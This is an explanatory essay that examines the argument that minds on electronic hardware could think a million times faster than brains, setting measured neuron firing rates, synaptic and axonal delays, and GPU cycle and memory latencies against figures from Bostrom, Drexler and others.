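# Are million-fold faster minds possible? The argument from neuron and transistor speeds

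## What the argument says and who has made it

The argument from neuron and transistor speeds concerns how fast a mind could run on electronic hardware. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second and send signals at about 100 metres a second or less. The transistors on a computer chip can switch billions of times a second, and electronic signals travel at close to the speed of light. Electronics is faster by a factor of a million or more on both measures, and since the 1980s several authors have concluded that a human-like mind could think about a million times faster if electronics did the work of its neurons. The idea is a standard part of the literature on superintelligence, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the name "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do whatever a human intellect can do, but much faster.

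### Neurons, transistors and two kinds of speed

A neuron is a nerve cell, and a human brain contains somewhat fewer than 100 billion of them. Short branches carry signals to the cell body, and a longer fibre, the axon, carries signals away from it. When enough input arrives within a short time, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along the axon. At the synapses, where the axon meets other cells, the spike triggers the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The mathematician John von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer and the Brain*, wrote that the pulse lasts about a millisecond and stressed that it either occurs or does not, which is why a neuron looks at first sight like a digital component. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it emits per second, measured in hertz (Hz), and its conduction velocity is the speed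 at which a spike travels along the axon.

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts, and a modern chip holds billions of them. A clock keeps them in step. On each tick, or clock cycle, signals pass through a few layers of switches and the chip stores the result for the next tick. At 2 gigahertz (2 billion ticks a second), one cycle lasts half a nanosecond (half a billionth of a second).

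Work is serial when each operation needs the result of the one before, and parallel when many operations can run at the same time. A thousand clerks can check a thousand invoices in the time one clerk takes to check one, but they cannot speed up a calculation in which each line depends on the line above. The number of operations in such a chain is its serial depth. The brain does an enormous number of slow operations at once, while a conventional processor does rather few at once, each very fast. Von Neumann warned that the two ways of working are not freely interchangeable. An operation that needs another's result cannot run alongside it, however much equipment is added, and a machine that does parallel work one piece at a time needs extra memory to hold the results of the finished pieces.

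A related difference, between latency and throughput, causes more confusion. Latency is the time from the start of one operation to its result. Throughput is how much work a machine completes per second, including everything it does in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one.

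The claim about fast minds concerns latency, the time one mind takes to do a given amount of thinking. The usual measure is the speedup factor, S, which is the biological time simulated divided by the clock time the simulation takes. At S = 1, the simulation runs at the speed of a living brain. A million people simulated at S = 1 would together have a million times the throughput of one person, but each would still need a year to do a year's thinking.

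### Bostrom's figures

The best-known statement of the numbers is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Bostrom puts the peak speed of biological neurons at about 200 Hz and the speed of a modern microprocessor at about 2 GHz. Axons carry spikes at 120 metres a second or less, and processing cores can communicate by light at 300 million metres a second. The divisions are short:

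- 2,000,000,000 Hz ÷ 200 Hz = 10,000,000
- 300,000,000 m/s ÷ 120 m/s = 2,500,000

The second figure slightly overstates the machine's advantage, because signals in optical fibres and cables travel at roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Bostrom allows for this in his calculations by using 70 per cent of the speed of light, which lowers the ratio to 1.75 million.

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at S = 1,000,000 a mind would live through a subjective year in about 31.5 seconds of clock time. One second outside would correspond to eleven and a half days. A thousand years would fit into eight and three quarter hours, which is why Bostrom says that an emulation at this speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. An emulation, or whole brain emulation, is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain in enough detail to behave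 as that brain would. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's passage at length. Bostrom's milder case is S = 10,000, where a year takes about 53 minutes and a doctoral thesis takes an afternoon. He says such a mind could watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for "several hours". His figure is a little high, since a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which is an hour and a quarter at this speed.

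Distances would also feel longer to a faster mind. Bostrom observes that a digital mind at S = 1,000,000 that crossed the globe as a signal would find the trip about as long as an air passenger does today, because light is roughly a million times faster than a jet plane. He also concedes in a note that a human-like mind might not stay sane and productive through thousands of subjective years. The millennium of work in a day is therefore an upper estimate, even if the hardware reaches the required speed.

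### Versions from 1950 to 2025

Comparisons of this kind predate the conclusion that much faster minds are possible. Alan Turing made one in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in typed conversation. He wrote that the parts of contemporary machines that could be regarded as counterparts of nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Turing drew no conclusion about fast minds from this. He treated the factor of a thousand as a "margin of safety" to cover the many ways in which a machine might lose speed while imitating a person, and he was willing to use all of it to reach an S of about 1. He thought that machines probably didn't need to be any faster and that the remaining problem was mainly programming.

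Nautilus' *Why is the human brain so efficient?* traces the comparison of computers with brains to von Neumann's book, which came eight years after Turing's remark and is certainly the first careful treatment. Von Neumann had to decide what to count as a neuron's reaction time. A pulse arriving at a synapse sets off a pulse in the next cell within a few ten-thousandths of a second, but that cell then needs about 0.015 seconds before it can respond normally again. He judged the longer time more significant. Vacuum tubes and transistors in the large machines of his day took between a millionth and a ten-millionth of a second, including recovery, which made them 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons. Had he used the shorter neural time, their lead would have been roughly fifty times smaller.

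Von Neumann also compared volume and energy use, and found neurons ahead of tubes and transistors by a factor of 100 million to a billion on both. Dividing this by the electronics' advantage in speed, he found that brain tissue could perform about 10,000 times as many actions per second as electronics of the same volume or drawing the same power. He concluded that natural systems tend to use more but slower components and artificial ones fewer but faster, and that we should therefore expect brains to be highly parallel and computers more serial. He also cautioned that a nerve cell may be more than one basic component. If its response depends on which combination of synapses receives pulses, then synapses should be counted instead, which raises the number of components in the brain by a factor of ten to a hundred. Electronics has become vastly smaller and more energy-efficient since 1958,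 so his numbers for size and energy are out of date. But his method is stricter than that of most later versions of the argument, because it always considers speed together with number and power.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued from fast components to fast minds when he estimated how fast an advanced AI system would think. Brains and the computers of the time worked so differently that he thought comparing them directly was almost useless. He instead considered hardware that copies the brain's structure. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches responded a hundred million times faster. Neural signals travel at under 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel a million times faster. He took the smaller ratio, because he expected signal speed to set the limit, and concluded that brainlike electronic devices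 would work "about a million times faster" than brains. He called the estimate crude. A synapse is more complex than a switch because it changes its own structure as the brain learns, so he imagined a tiny mechanical computer and construction machinery beside every artificial synapse. He thought that with parts this small, a brainlike structure would fit into less than a cubic centimetre, and the shorter signal paths would raise the speedup above ten million unless cooling limited it. Nobody could build such hardware in 1986, and the estimate depends on mature nanotechnology, meaning the ability to build machines atom by atom.

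Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an AI theorist, discussed the subject in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Bostrom cites that chapter when he gives his own reasons for thinking a millionfold speedup is possible. Bostrom's figures for fast emulations appear several pages apart from his figures for neurons and transistors, and in the main text he does not derive one from the other. He infers from the 200 Hz figure that the brain must rely on massive parallelism and cannot quickly perform a computation with many sequential steps. He writes that anything the brain does in under a second can use hardly more than a hundred sequential steps.

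He uses the speed of 120 metres a second to calculate how large a brain could be if a signal had to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. A spike travels 0.6 metres in the 5 milliseconds available each way, so the brain could be a sphere 0.6 metres across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system under the same rule could be as large as a dwarf planet.

Bostrom reasons from the speed of components to the speed of minds in an endnote. He writes that a speedup of at least a million is physically possible, and supports this with three comparisons: light is more than a million times faster than neural transmission, transistors run at more than a million times the frequency of neurons, and a synaptic spike gives off more than a million times the heat that thermodynamics requires. His conclusion concerns what is physically possible, and he bases it on energy as well as the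 two speeds. The emulations at S = 10,000 and S = 1,000,000 in the main text illustrate what such speeds would mean, and he doesn't specify a date or machine for them.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate that a mind on current hardware could run 10,000 times faster than a human brain, even if it takes a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike.

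| Version | Ratio of component speeds | Speedup stated for a mind | Hardware in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 1,000 | none | computers of 1950 |
| von Neumann, 1958 | 10,000 to 100,000 | none | tubes and early transistors |
| Drexler, 1986 | 100 million (switches), 1 million (signals) | 1 million; over 10 million if compact | future nanotechnology |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 10 million (switches), 2.5 million (signals) | at least 1 million | anything physics allows |
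| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | about 10 million (switches) | 10,000 | existing transistors |

The ratio has grown since von Neumann almost entirely because electronics got faster, not because of any discovery about thinking. His neuron, with its recovery time of 0.015 seconds, could respond about 67 times a second, compared with 200 in Bostrom's book, while the electronic step shrank from a microsecond or a tenth of a microsecond to half a nanosecond. No author who states a speedup takes it directly from the ratio of switching speeds. Drexler reduces the ratio by a factor of a hundred because signals are slower than switches, and Yudkowsky and Soares reduce it by a factor of a thousand to account for the complexity of a spike. They disagree about how much of the raw ratio would carry over to a working mind, which is the same uncertainty that Turing covered with his margin of safety.

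### Three claims of different strength

People who say that minds could run a million times faster may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The weakest claim is that no law of nature rules out an arrangement of matter that thinks like a human being at S = 1,000,000. Bostrom's endnote makes this claim, which can hold for much larger speedups too. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a computer working at the limits set by basic physics, which would run a brain emulation at a speedup of about 4 × 10²⁹ if the work could be divided finely enough. Bostrom says the device is not a technological proposal. Yudkowsky and Soares also write about what physics allows, and they go well past their figure for current chips, to minds "tens of thousands (if not millions or billions)" of times faster than human ones. Drexler's forecast is also closest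 to this claim, because it depends on a kind of hardware that was supported only by physical theory when he wrote.

A stronger claim is that present silicon could do it, given a purpose-built machine and an unlimited budget. The 10,000-fold figure is a claim of this kind. It depends on today's transistors and on the wiring, memory and cooling that engineers can build around them, so physical limits a million times further off don't support it.

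The strongest claim is that existing machines already think a million times faster than brains. Nobody cited above asserts this, though readers who see "2 GHz against 200 Hz" may well infer it. The only way to settle it is to time a simulation of neural tissue against the tissue itself, or an AI system against a person at the same task. The second comparison is more complicated because an AI system need not do the task by anything like the steps a brain takes.

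Turing and von Neumann make none of these claims. They establish that the components differ in speed, which everybody accepts.

### The argument in five steps

All versions assume that electronics can do what neurons do. Turing based a related assumption on the universality of digital computers. With enough storage and speed, any digital computer can mimic any machine that moves between definite, separate states, although he did not think that a mind, if mechanical, would strictly be such a machine. Drexler compared copying a brain to photocopying a text, which can be done without reading it. The question of speed arises only if electronics can do what neurons do, and even then the millionfold conclusion needs five further things to be true.

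1. The neuron figure is the right one. Two hundred hertz is a peak firing rate, and the argument uses it as the pace at which a brain gets through the successive steps of a thought. If neurons in the thinking brain mostly fire more slowly than that, the ratio grows. If the brain makes use of the timing of spikes to within a millisecond, a simulation has to advance in steps of a millisecond instead of five, and Bostrom's 10 million shrinks to 2 million.

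2. The clock figure is the right one. Two gigahertz is the rate at which a chip ticks. The argument needs it to be the rate at which a chip can finish operations that depend on one another, and some of those, such as fetching a number from distant memory, take many ticks.

3. A neural step needs few transistor steps in series. Let f be the rate of neural steps, c the clock rate, and k the number of clock cycles that must follow one another to carry out one neural step. Then S = c ÷ (k × f), or with Bostrom's figures 10,000,000 ÷ k. A millionfold speedup leaves room for ten cycles per neural step, and a thousand cycles bring S down to 10,000. Only the serial depth enters into k. Thousands of transistors that work side by side on one neuron add nothing to it, provided the machine is dedicated hardware, with its own circuit for every neuron or connection. On shared hardware, where each processor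 handles many neurons in turn, the waiting counts as well.

4. Signals can arrive in time. A spike at 120 metres a second crosses 12 centimetres of brain in one millisecond. At S = 1,000,000 the machine has one nanosecond for the corresponding journey, and light covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. The ratio of signal speeds therefore carries over in full only to a machine about as large as a brain. One that is ten times as wide loses a factor of ten, and Drexler's cubic centimetre gains one.

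5. The machine can be powered and cooled. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine that spent the same energy on each neural event would need 20 megawatts at S = 1,000,000, because a million times as many events would take place in each second, and all of that power would turn into heat. Drexler accepted this and sketched a block the size of a coffee mug that drew 15 megawatts and shed it into three tons of near-boiling water a minute. His sketch assumes that the artificial parts are as thrifty as the natural ones. By von Neumann's figures the electronics of the 1950s used about 10,000 times more energy per action than neurons did, while the thermodynamic minimum lies, on Bostrom's account, more than a million times below what a synaptic spike gives off. A speedup that physics permits could for this reason alone remain out of reach of any machine made from the chips now on sale.

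## What has been measured in neurons: firing rates, delays and the pace of thought

Bostrom's comparison uses 200 Hz as a peak firing rate. Most neurons fire far more slowly almost all of the time, and some can fire faster. The figure also describes how often a neuron sends signals, not how quickly it responds to one.

### How often neurons fire

Recordings from single human neurons are rare because they require electrodes inside the brain, so researchers usually depend on patients who have them for medical reasons. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* (Schonhaut, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 1,854 neurons in 28 neurosurgical patients navigating a virtual environment. The median rate was 2.0 spikes a second, and half of the neurons fired between 0.8 and 5.0 times a second. Medians for the seven brain regions ranged from 1.5 spikes a second in the amygdala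 to 3.4 in the superior temporal gyrus. Some signals combined the spikes of several cells that the electrode could not tell apart, so individual cells may have fired even less. The patients were awake and doing memory tasks, so inactivity does not explain the low rates.

Other recordings from the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, show roughly similar rates. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* gives typical averages of 0.1 to 1.4 spikes a second, although some studies report 4 to 7. It also cites recordings from sleeping people in which pyramidal cells, the excitatory neurons that make up most of the cortex, fired about 0.3 times a second. Interneurons, which mostly inhibit other cells, fired about twice a second.

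An average describes these neurons badly, because a few very active ones produce most of the spikes. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) estimates that in a small column of mouse sensory cortex, about 15 per cent of neurons fire less than once in a hundred seconds, while about 25 per cent fire more than ten times a second. In the recordings behind this estimate, the slower half of the neurons produced only 4.1 per cent of the spikes. Rates are also uneven when the brain responds to a stimulus. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that firing rates during responses to tones, measured in 50-millisecond periods, followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve and the rates have a long upper tail.

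The recording method can distort the average firing rate. Experimenters used to push a single electrode through the cortex until they met a neuron that was firing vigorously, which favoured the busiest cells. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* therefore divides many published rates by about ten, on the grounds that some 90 per cent of neurons are too quiet for such electrodes to detect. Levenstein and Okun doubt that so many cells are silent. They cite recordings from mouse cortex made with fine glass pipettes, which don't favour active cells. Only 14 of the 106 neurons recorded were silent. The curve they fitted to the other cells has a mean of about 8 spikes a second, so a tenfold correction looks too large, at least for that tissue.

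Energy use provides an independent estimate for humans. In 2003, Lennie calculated how much energy the cortex uses for spikes and how much each spike needs. AI Impacts gives the result as 0.16 spikes a second for an average cortical neuron and considers a rate much above 1 unlikely. This is fifty times lower than the mouse figure, and differences between species, brain areas and methods may all contribute. The human average is therefore quite uncertain, but every estimate is far below 200 spikes a second.

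Fast-spiking cells, a type of inhibitory interneuron, are at the other extreme. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, tested 92 of them in slices of living cortex from 24 surgical patients. They injected half-second pulses of current, raising the current until the spikes became too small to count as full ones. On average, the cells fired 338 spikes a second over the half second, and the shortest gap between two spikes corresponded to a rate of 453 a second. Measured by its shortest gap, one cell reached 856. Monkey cells were faster, at 450 and 611 on the same two measures. These are maximum rates under artificial stimulation, and a cell in a working brain may not come near them. They are consistent with the limit of 250 to 1,000 spikes a second that AI Impacts infers from the recovery time after a spike.

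Among these measurements, 200 hertz is closest to the firing rate within a burst. Levenstein and Okun note that pyramidal cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, have very different average rates but all fire bursts with gaps of about 5 milliseconds, or about 200 hertz. It is not an average rate, since it is a hundred times the median in Schonhaut and colleagues' patients, nor is it a maximum, since an ordinary human fast-spiking cell can exceed it.

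### Why a firing rate is not a clock

Circuits on a chip wait for a clock tick, but a neuron can fire at any moment once it has recovered from its last spike. According to Levenstein and Okun, the gaps between a typical neuron's spikes range from milliseconds to minutes. A neuron that fires twice a second on average can respond in less than half a second, just as a fire brigade that gets two calls a day may leave the station within a minute of each. Dividing 2 GHz by a typical firing rate of 1 or 2 Hz gives a ratio of a billion or more, but that ratio does not measure how quickly neurons can pass a result along a chain.

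Between spikes, a neuron adds up its input. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across its membrane, and the voltage then drifts back towards its resting level. The membrane time constant is the time a disturbance takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size. Wang and colleagues measured a constant of about 10 milliseconds in human fast-spiking cells, and values between 10 and 20 milliseconds are common in pyramidal cells. With a constant of 10 milliseconds, an input still has 90 per cent of its effect after 1 millisecond and less than 1 per cent after 50. The neuron therefore responds continuously to whatever has arrived in roughly the last 10 or 20 milliseconds. A neuron that stays silent has still processed its input, since other inputs might have made it fire.

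A cell with a window this long can still produce precisely timed spikes, because a strong volley of input drives its voltage over the threshold quickly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites measurements in which a single fibre of the optic nerve signalled the arrival of its preferred visual feature with a precision of 1 millisecond. Hearing depends on even finer timing. People locate low-pitched sounds partly by the difference in arrival time between the two ears, which is at most about 0.7 milliseconds, and in good conditions they can detect differences of about 0.01 milliseconds. The brain combines the signals of many neurons to do this. A simulation that rounded every spike to the nearest 5 milliseconds, as a literal reading of 200 Hz would suggest, would lose the difference. It is much less clear that reasoning depends on timing this fine.

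### Delays at synapses and along axons

In a chain of neurons, the delay from one cell to the next matters more than either cell's average firing rate. This delay includes the time the spike takes to travel along the axon and cross the synapse, and the time the receiving cell's voltage takes to reach its threshold.

A signal usually takes between half a millisecond and a millisecond to cross a synapse, and somewhat less at the fastest synapses. In that time, the first cell releases chemicals, which spread across a narrow gap and open channels in the next cell. The time the next cell then takes to reach its firing threshold varies more. It can be a millisecond or two if many inputs arrive together, or most of the window over which the membrane adds up inputs if they arrive gradually.

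The travel time depends on the fibre. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up the spike. In these fibres, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, by about 6 metres a second for each micrometre (thousandth of a millimetre). A speed of 120 metres a second therefore requires a fibre about 20 micrometres thick, a size found in the nerves that connect the spinal cord with the muscles. Most axons that link the two halves of the brain are about a micrometre thick or less, so their spikes travel at about 6 metres a second or slower and take about 17 milliseconds or more to cover 10 centimetres.

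Axons without myelin are even slower. Those that carry dull pain and warmth from the skin conduct at about 0.5 to 2 metres a second. Thin local axons within the cortex often conduct at only a few tenths of a metre a second. At 0.3 metres a second, a spike takes over 3 milliseconds to travel one millimetre.

Most of the brain's own fibres are slower than Bostrom's 120 metres a second, so his figure understates the advantage of wires over them. His more careful ratio of 1.75 million assumes signals at 70 per cent of the speed of light. At that signal speed, the ratio is 35 million for a spike travelling at 6 metres a second and 210 million for one at 1 metre a second. Drexler's figure of under 100 metres a second is conservative for the same reason.

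### How many steps fit into an act of recognition

Timing whole mental acts provides a check on the figures for single cells. In *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996), Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each. The participants had to release a button if the picture contained an animal, and they were right about 94 per cent of the time. Electrodes on the scalp showed that the brain's responses to pictures with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Participants typically took a little under half a second to release the button.

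Recognition itself may take slightly longer than 150 milliseconds, since part of the early difference could come from simple features such as colour or texture. The reaction times set an upper limit, and even they leave little time for long chains of operations. If the signal passes through about ten groups of neurons in succession in 150 milliseconds, each group has about 15 milliseconds, which is about what one would expect from synaptic and axonal delays plus the membrane's window. In that time a neuron firing at 100 Hz could emit one or two spikes, so the next group has to respond before each cell's average rate could be measured.

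In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard noted that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while people can do complex things in a few hundred milliseconds. Such an act can therefore contain at most about a hundred neural steps in succession. AI programs of the time needed millions of steps, so Feldman and Ballard argued for models that do much more of their work in parallel. Bostrom's figure of a hundred sequential steps is a version of this hundred-step rule.

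The rule is an inference, and the number of steps depends on how long each one takes. Half a second contains 500 steps of 1 millisecond, 100 steps of 5 milliseconds or about 33 steps of 15 milliseconds. Because of feedback between brain areas, the steps are also not cleanly separate. The rule covers only quick acts; an hour's work on a proof has room for 720,000 successive steps of 5 milliseconds.

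The rule makes a fast machine easier to build, because seeing and recognising do not inherently require the long chains of steps in a conventional program. Dedicated hardware would need only about a hundred successive steps to reproduce half a second of perception, and at S = 1,000,000 it would have to finish them in half a microsecond.

### Ten bits per second

People who discuss the speed of thought now often cite a much smaller number. Zheng and Meister conclude in their review that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

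They count how many different actions a person could take in a given time, including only differences that matter for the task. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which makes 10 bits a second. Ten bits, the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, are enough to pick one of 1,024 possibilities. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister explained the figure as a choice among about 1,000 strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second.

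Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, then solve it without seeing it. Specifying one arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits, and a record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in nearly 18 bits a second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5.

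The number is rough. The same review lists 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects over half a second. It gives 39 for speech in 17 languages but about 13 for listening to English, probably partly because the two calculations remove different amounts of the predictability in language. At the lower end, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates that cognitive control, the process that selects what reaches the conscious mind, handles 3 to 4 bits a second. The estimate is based on how accurately people responded as the experiment varied the uncertainty of a stimulus and how long they saw it.

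Zheng and Meister contrast these rates with those of the senses. The 6 million cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, around 100 million times as much as a person acts on. They consider the objection that people absorb far more without being aware of it. In their main example, kittens raised among vertical stripes developed altered visual circuits, but learning that most edges are near vertical takes only about 2 bits.

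The most substantial published objection concerns movement. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but object that it does not seem to cover movements people control unconsciously. They argue that this control uses most neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei had earlier called the finding on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025).

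The disagreement is largely about what to count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the rate as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can eliminate per second. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the outcome, but pressing the same key a little harder does not. The measure also leaves out the many fine adjustments people make to keep their balance while walking. The narrower count seems right for an argument about the speed of thinking, because both sides think the limit applies to deliberate activities such as planning and reasoning.

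Even so, 10 bits a second is a throughput, and it does not determine the speed of any component. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cortical neuron, firing a few times a second, transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the entire person. The rate also does not determine how many steps lie behind a choice or how long the choice takes. A participant in Thorpe's experiment needed under half a second to make a decision worth at most 1 bit. Dividing a chip's data rate by 10 bits a second would give an enormous ratio unrelated to S. A copy of a human mind running at S = 1,000,000 would make choices worth about 10 million bits in each second of clock time, but still only 10 bits in each second of its own experience.

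The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit that neural engineering may never be able to bypass. He was talking about brains made of ordinary neurons. If every spike, synapse and axon worked faster by the same factor, the limit would rise by that factor too.

The review supports one assumption behind the interest in fast minds, that deliberate thought is mostly serial. People who face two tasks at once have to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't. As long as a mind follows one line of thought at a time, speeding up each step will get it to a conclusion sooner, but adding neurons may not.

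### Which neural time to compare with a clock cycle

The ratio of a neural interval to a 2 GHz clock cycle depends on which interval is used, and the plausible choices differ by a factor of 10,000. A quiet cortical cell spikes about once a second, but it can respond to input much sooner than that. Five milliseconds is a reasonable figure for one step in a chain of neurons, though probably a low one, since Thorpe's result suggests 15 milliseconds per stage.

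A simulation that has to preserve the timing of individual spikes needs a finer timestep, often 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. With 0.1-millisecond steps, a 2 GHz machine could not reach S = 1,000,000 even if it finished every step in a single clock cycle.

| Neural time unit | What it corresponds to | Ratio to a 2 GHz clock cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | gap between spikes at 1 Hz | 2,000,000,000 |
| 5 milliseconds | gap between spikes at 200 Hz; one step in the hundred-step rule | 10,000,000 |
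| 1 millisecond | precision of a spike in an optic nerve fibre; a slow synaptic delay | 2,000,000 |
| 0.1 milliseconds | a fine simulation timestep | 200,000 |

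## What has been measured in chips: why a gigahertz clock is not a gigahertz of thought

The other half of Bostrom's ratio is the 2 GHz clock. Most operations on a chip take longer than one cycle, and some take thousands. When each operation has to wait for the result of the one before it, those longer delays determine how fast the whole chain runs.

Most of the measurements below come from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems. Three generations of Nvidia GPUs are relevant: the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022) and the B200 (announced in 2024).

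### From one transistor to one cycle

A transistor in a modern chip can switch in about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), or a few picoseconds if it has to charge a wire and several other transistors. A handful of transistors make a logic gate, which combines two or more signals in very roughly 10 picoseconds. Useful operations need many gates in a row, so designers typically place a few dozen between clock ticks and choose a clock rate that gives the slowest chain time to finish. A 2 GHz cycle lasts 500 picoseconds, hundreds of times longer than a single transistor needs to switch. Drexler's ratio of 100 million implies a switching time of about 10 picoseconds, so it leaves out this chain of gates. Bostrom's ratio of 10 million already includes it.

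Even simple arithmetic takes more than one cycle. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks*, Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran (2025) timed chains of calculations, in which each calculation needed the previous result, on an H100 and an RTX 5080, a consumer graphics card. Each step took 4 cycles for both whole numbers and fractions at ordinary precision. A GPU can begin other calculations during those cycles, but a single chain advances at a quarter of the clock rate. At double precision, the H100 took about 8 cycles a step and the RTX 5080 about 64, probably because each RTX 5080 core has only two double-precision circuits, compared with 64 in each H100 core.

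AI programs consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which combine large grids of numbers, and GPUs have special circuits for them. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports a latency of about 11 cycles for one matrix instruction on the B200, compared with 32 to 128 on the H100's generation. The B200 figure is probably shorter than the full time to a result, and may instead be how soon the next instruction can start. The smallest matrices in that comparison need 65,536 multiplications, and the rate given in *Nvidia's B200*, by the hardware-testing site Chips and Cheese, works out at 4,096 per cycle for a core, so the multiplications alone would take 16 cycles.

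### Reading from memory

A core can hold only a small part of the data it works on and must fetch the rest. It first checks the L1 cache, a small memory inside the core, then the L2 cache, a larger memory that the cores share, and finally main memory, on separate chips beside the processor. On the B200, the L1 cache holds up to 256 kilobytes per core, the L2 cache holds 126 megabytes, and main memory holds 192 gigabytes.

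The usual way to time a memory read is pointer chasing. The tester fills the memory with addresses, each giving the location of the next. The chip can't begin a read until it has finished the previous one, so the test measures the delay of reads in a serial chain.

Chips and Cheese timed a read from the B200's L1 cache at 19.6 nanoseconds, or 39 cycles, which implies a clock of about 2 GHz. A read from the nearer part of the L2 cache took about 150 nanoseconds. The B200 has two pieces of silicon, called dies, each with its own share of the L2 cache and main memory. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives 136 nanoseconds for the L2 cache, 295 for the same die's main memory and 489 for the other die's.

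Measurements of L2 cache latency vary with the method. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) reports that a read on the B200 takes about 364 cycles from the near half of the cache and 725 from the far half, or roughly 180 and 360 nanoseconds at 2 GHz. Reading from the far half may therefore take longer than reading from near main memory. The penalty for crossing to the other half is smaller on older chips with a single die. It is about 170 cycles on the H20, a relative of the H100, according to *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026). The chip is only a few centimetres across, so most of that delay must come from the circuits that route the request.

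Passing a result from one core to another also takes time. Chips and Cheese passed a value back and forth between pairs of cores on a B200 and measured delays of 90 to 100 nanoseconds for some pairs and 190 to 220 for others, probably those with cores on different dies. A message to a separate chip typically takes about a microsecond or more, even inside one server, because circuits and software at both ends have to handle it.

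### Erdil's argument

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024), the researcher Ege Erdil uses delays like these to argue that a GPU's clock of about 1 GHz and a neuron's firing rate of 1 to 100 Hz do not show that AI systems think many orders of magnitude faster than people. He writes that the clock's period of about a nanosecond does not match the time any useful computation on the chip takes.

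His example is the A100, a GPU that runs at 1.41 GHz. Access to its L1 cache takes about 30 cycles, and access to its L2 cache takes 200 to 350. Because of these delays and the time needed to set up a program, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. A multiplication large enough to use most of the chip's arithmetic capacity takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 cycles.

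Erdil then estimates the speed of a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A typical large model might have 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that must run in sequence. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model can produce 50 tokens a second, which he considers not too far from human reading speed. The GPU can work on many users' requests during those 20 milliseconds, but it cannot start a user's next token early, because each token depends on the one before it. He concludes that throughput is a better basis for comparing AI systems with people.

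The 20 milliseconds depend on an economic choice as well as on the hardware. Two hundred of the smallest multiplications would take only 0.9 milliseconds but would leave most of the A100 idle. A large model's matrices are too big for one chip to process that quickly, so an operator who wanted the shorter time would have to use a smaller model or divide each multiplication among many chips. Erdil's figure applies to an operator who wants to make full use of each chip, and is not a lower limit on the time a neural network needs.

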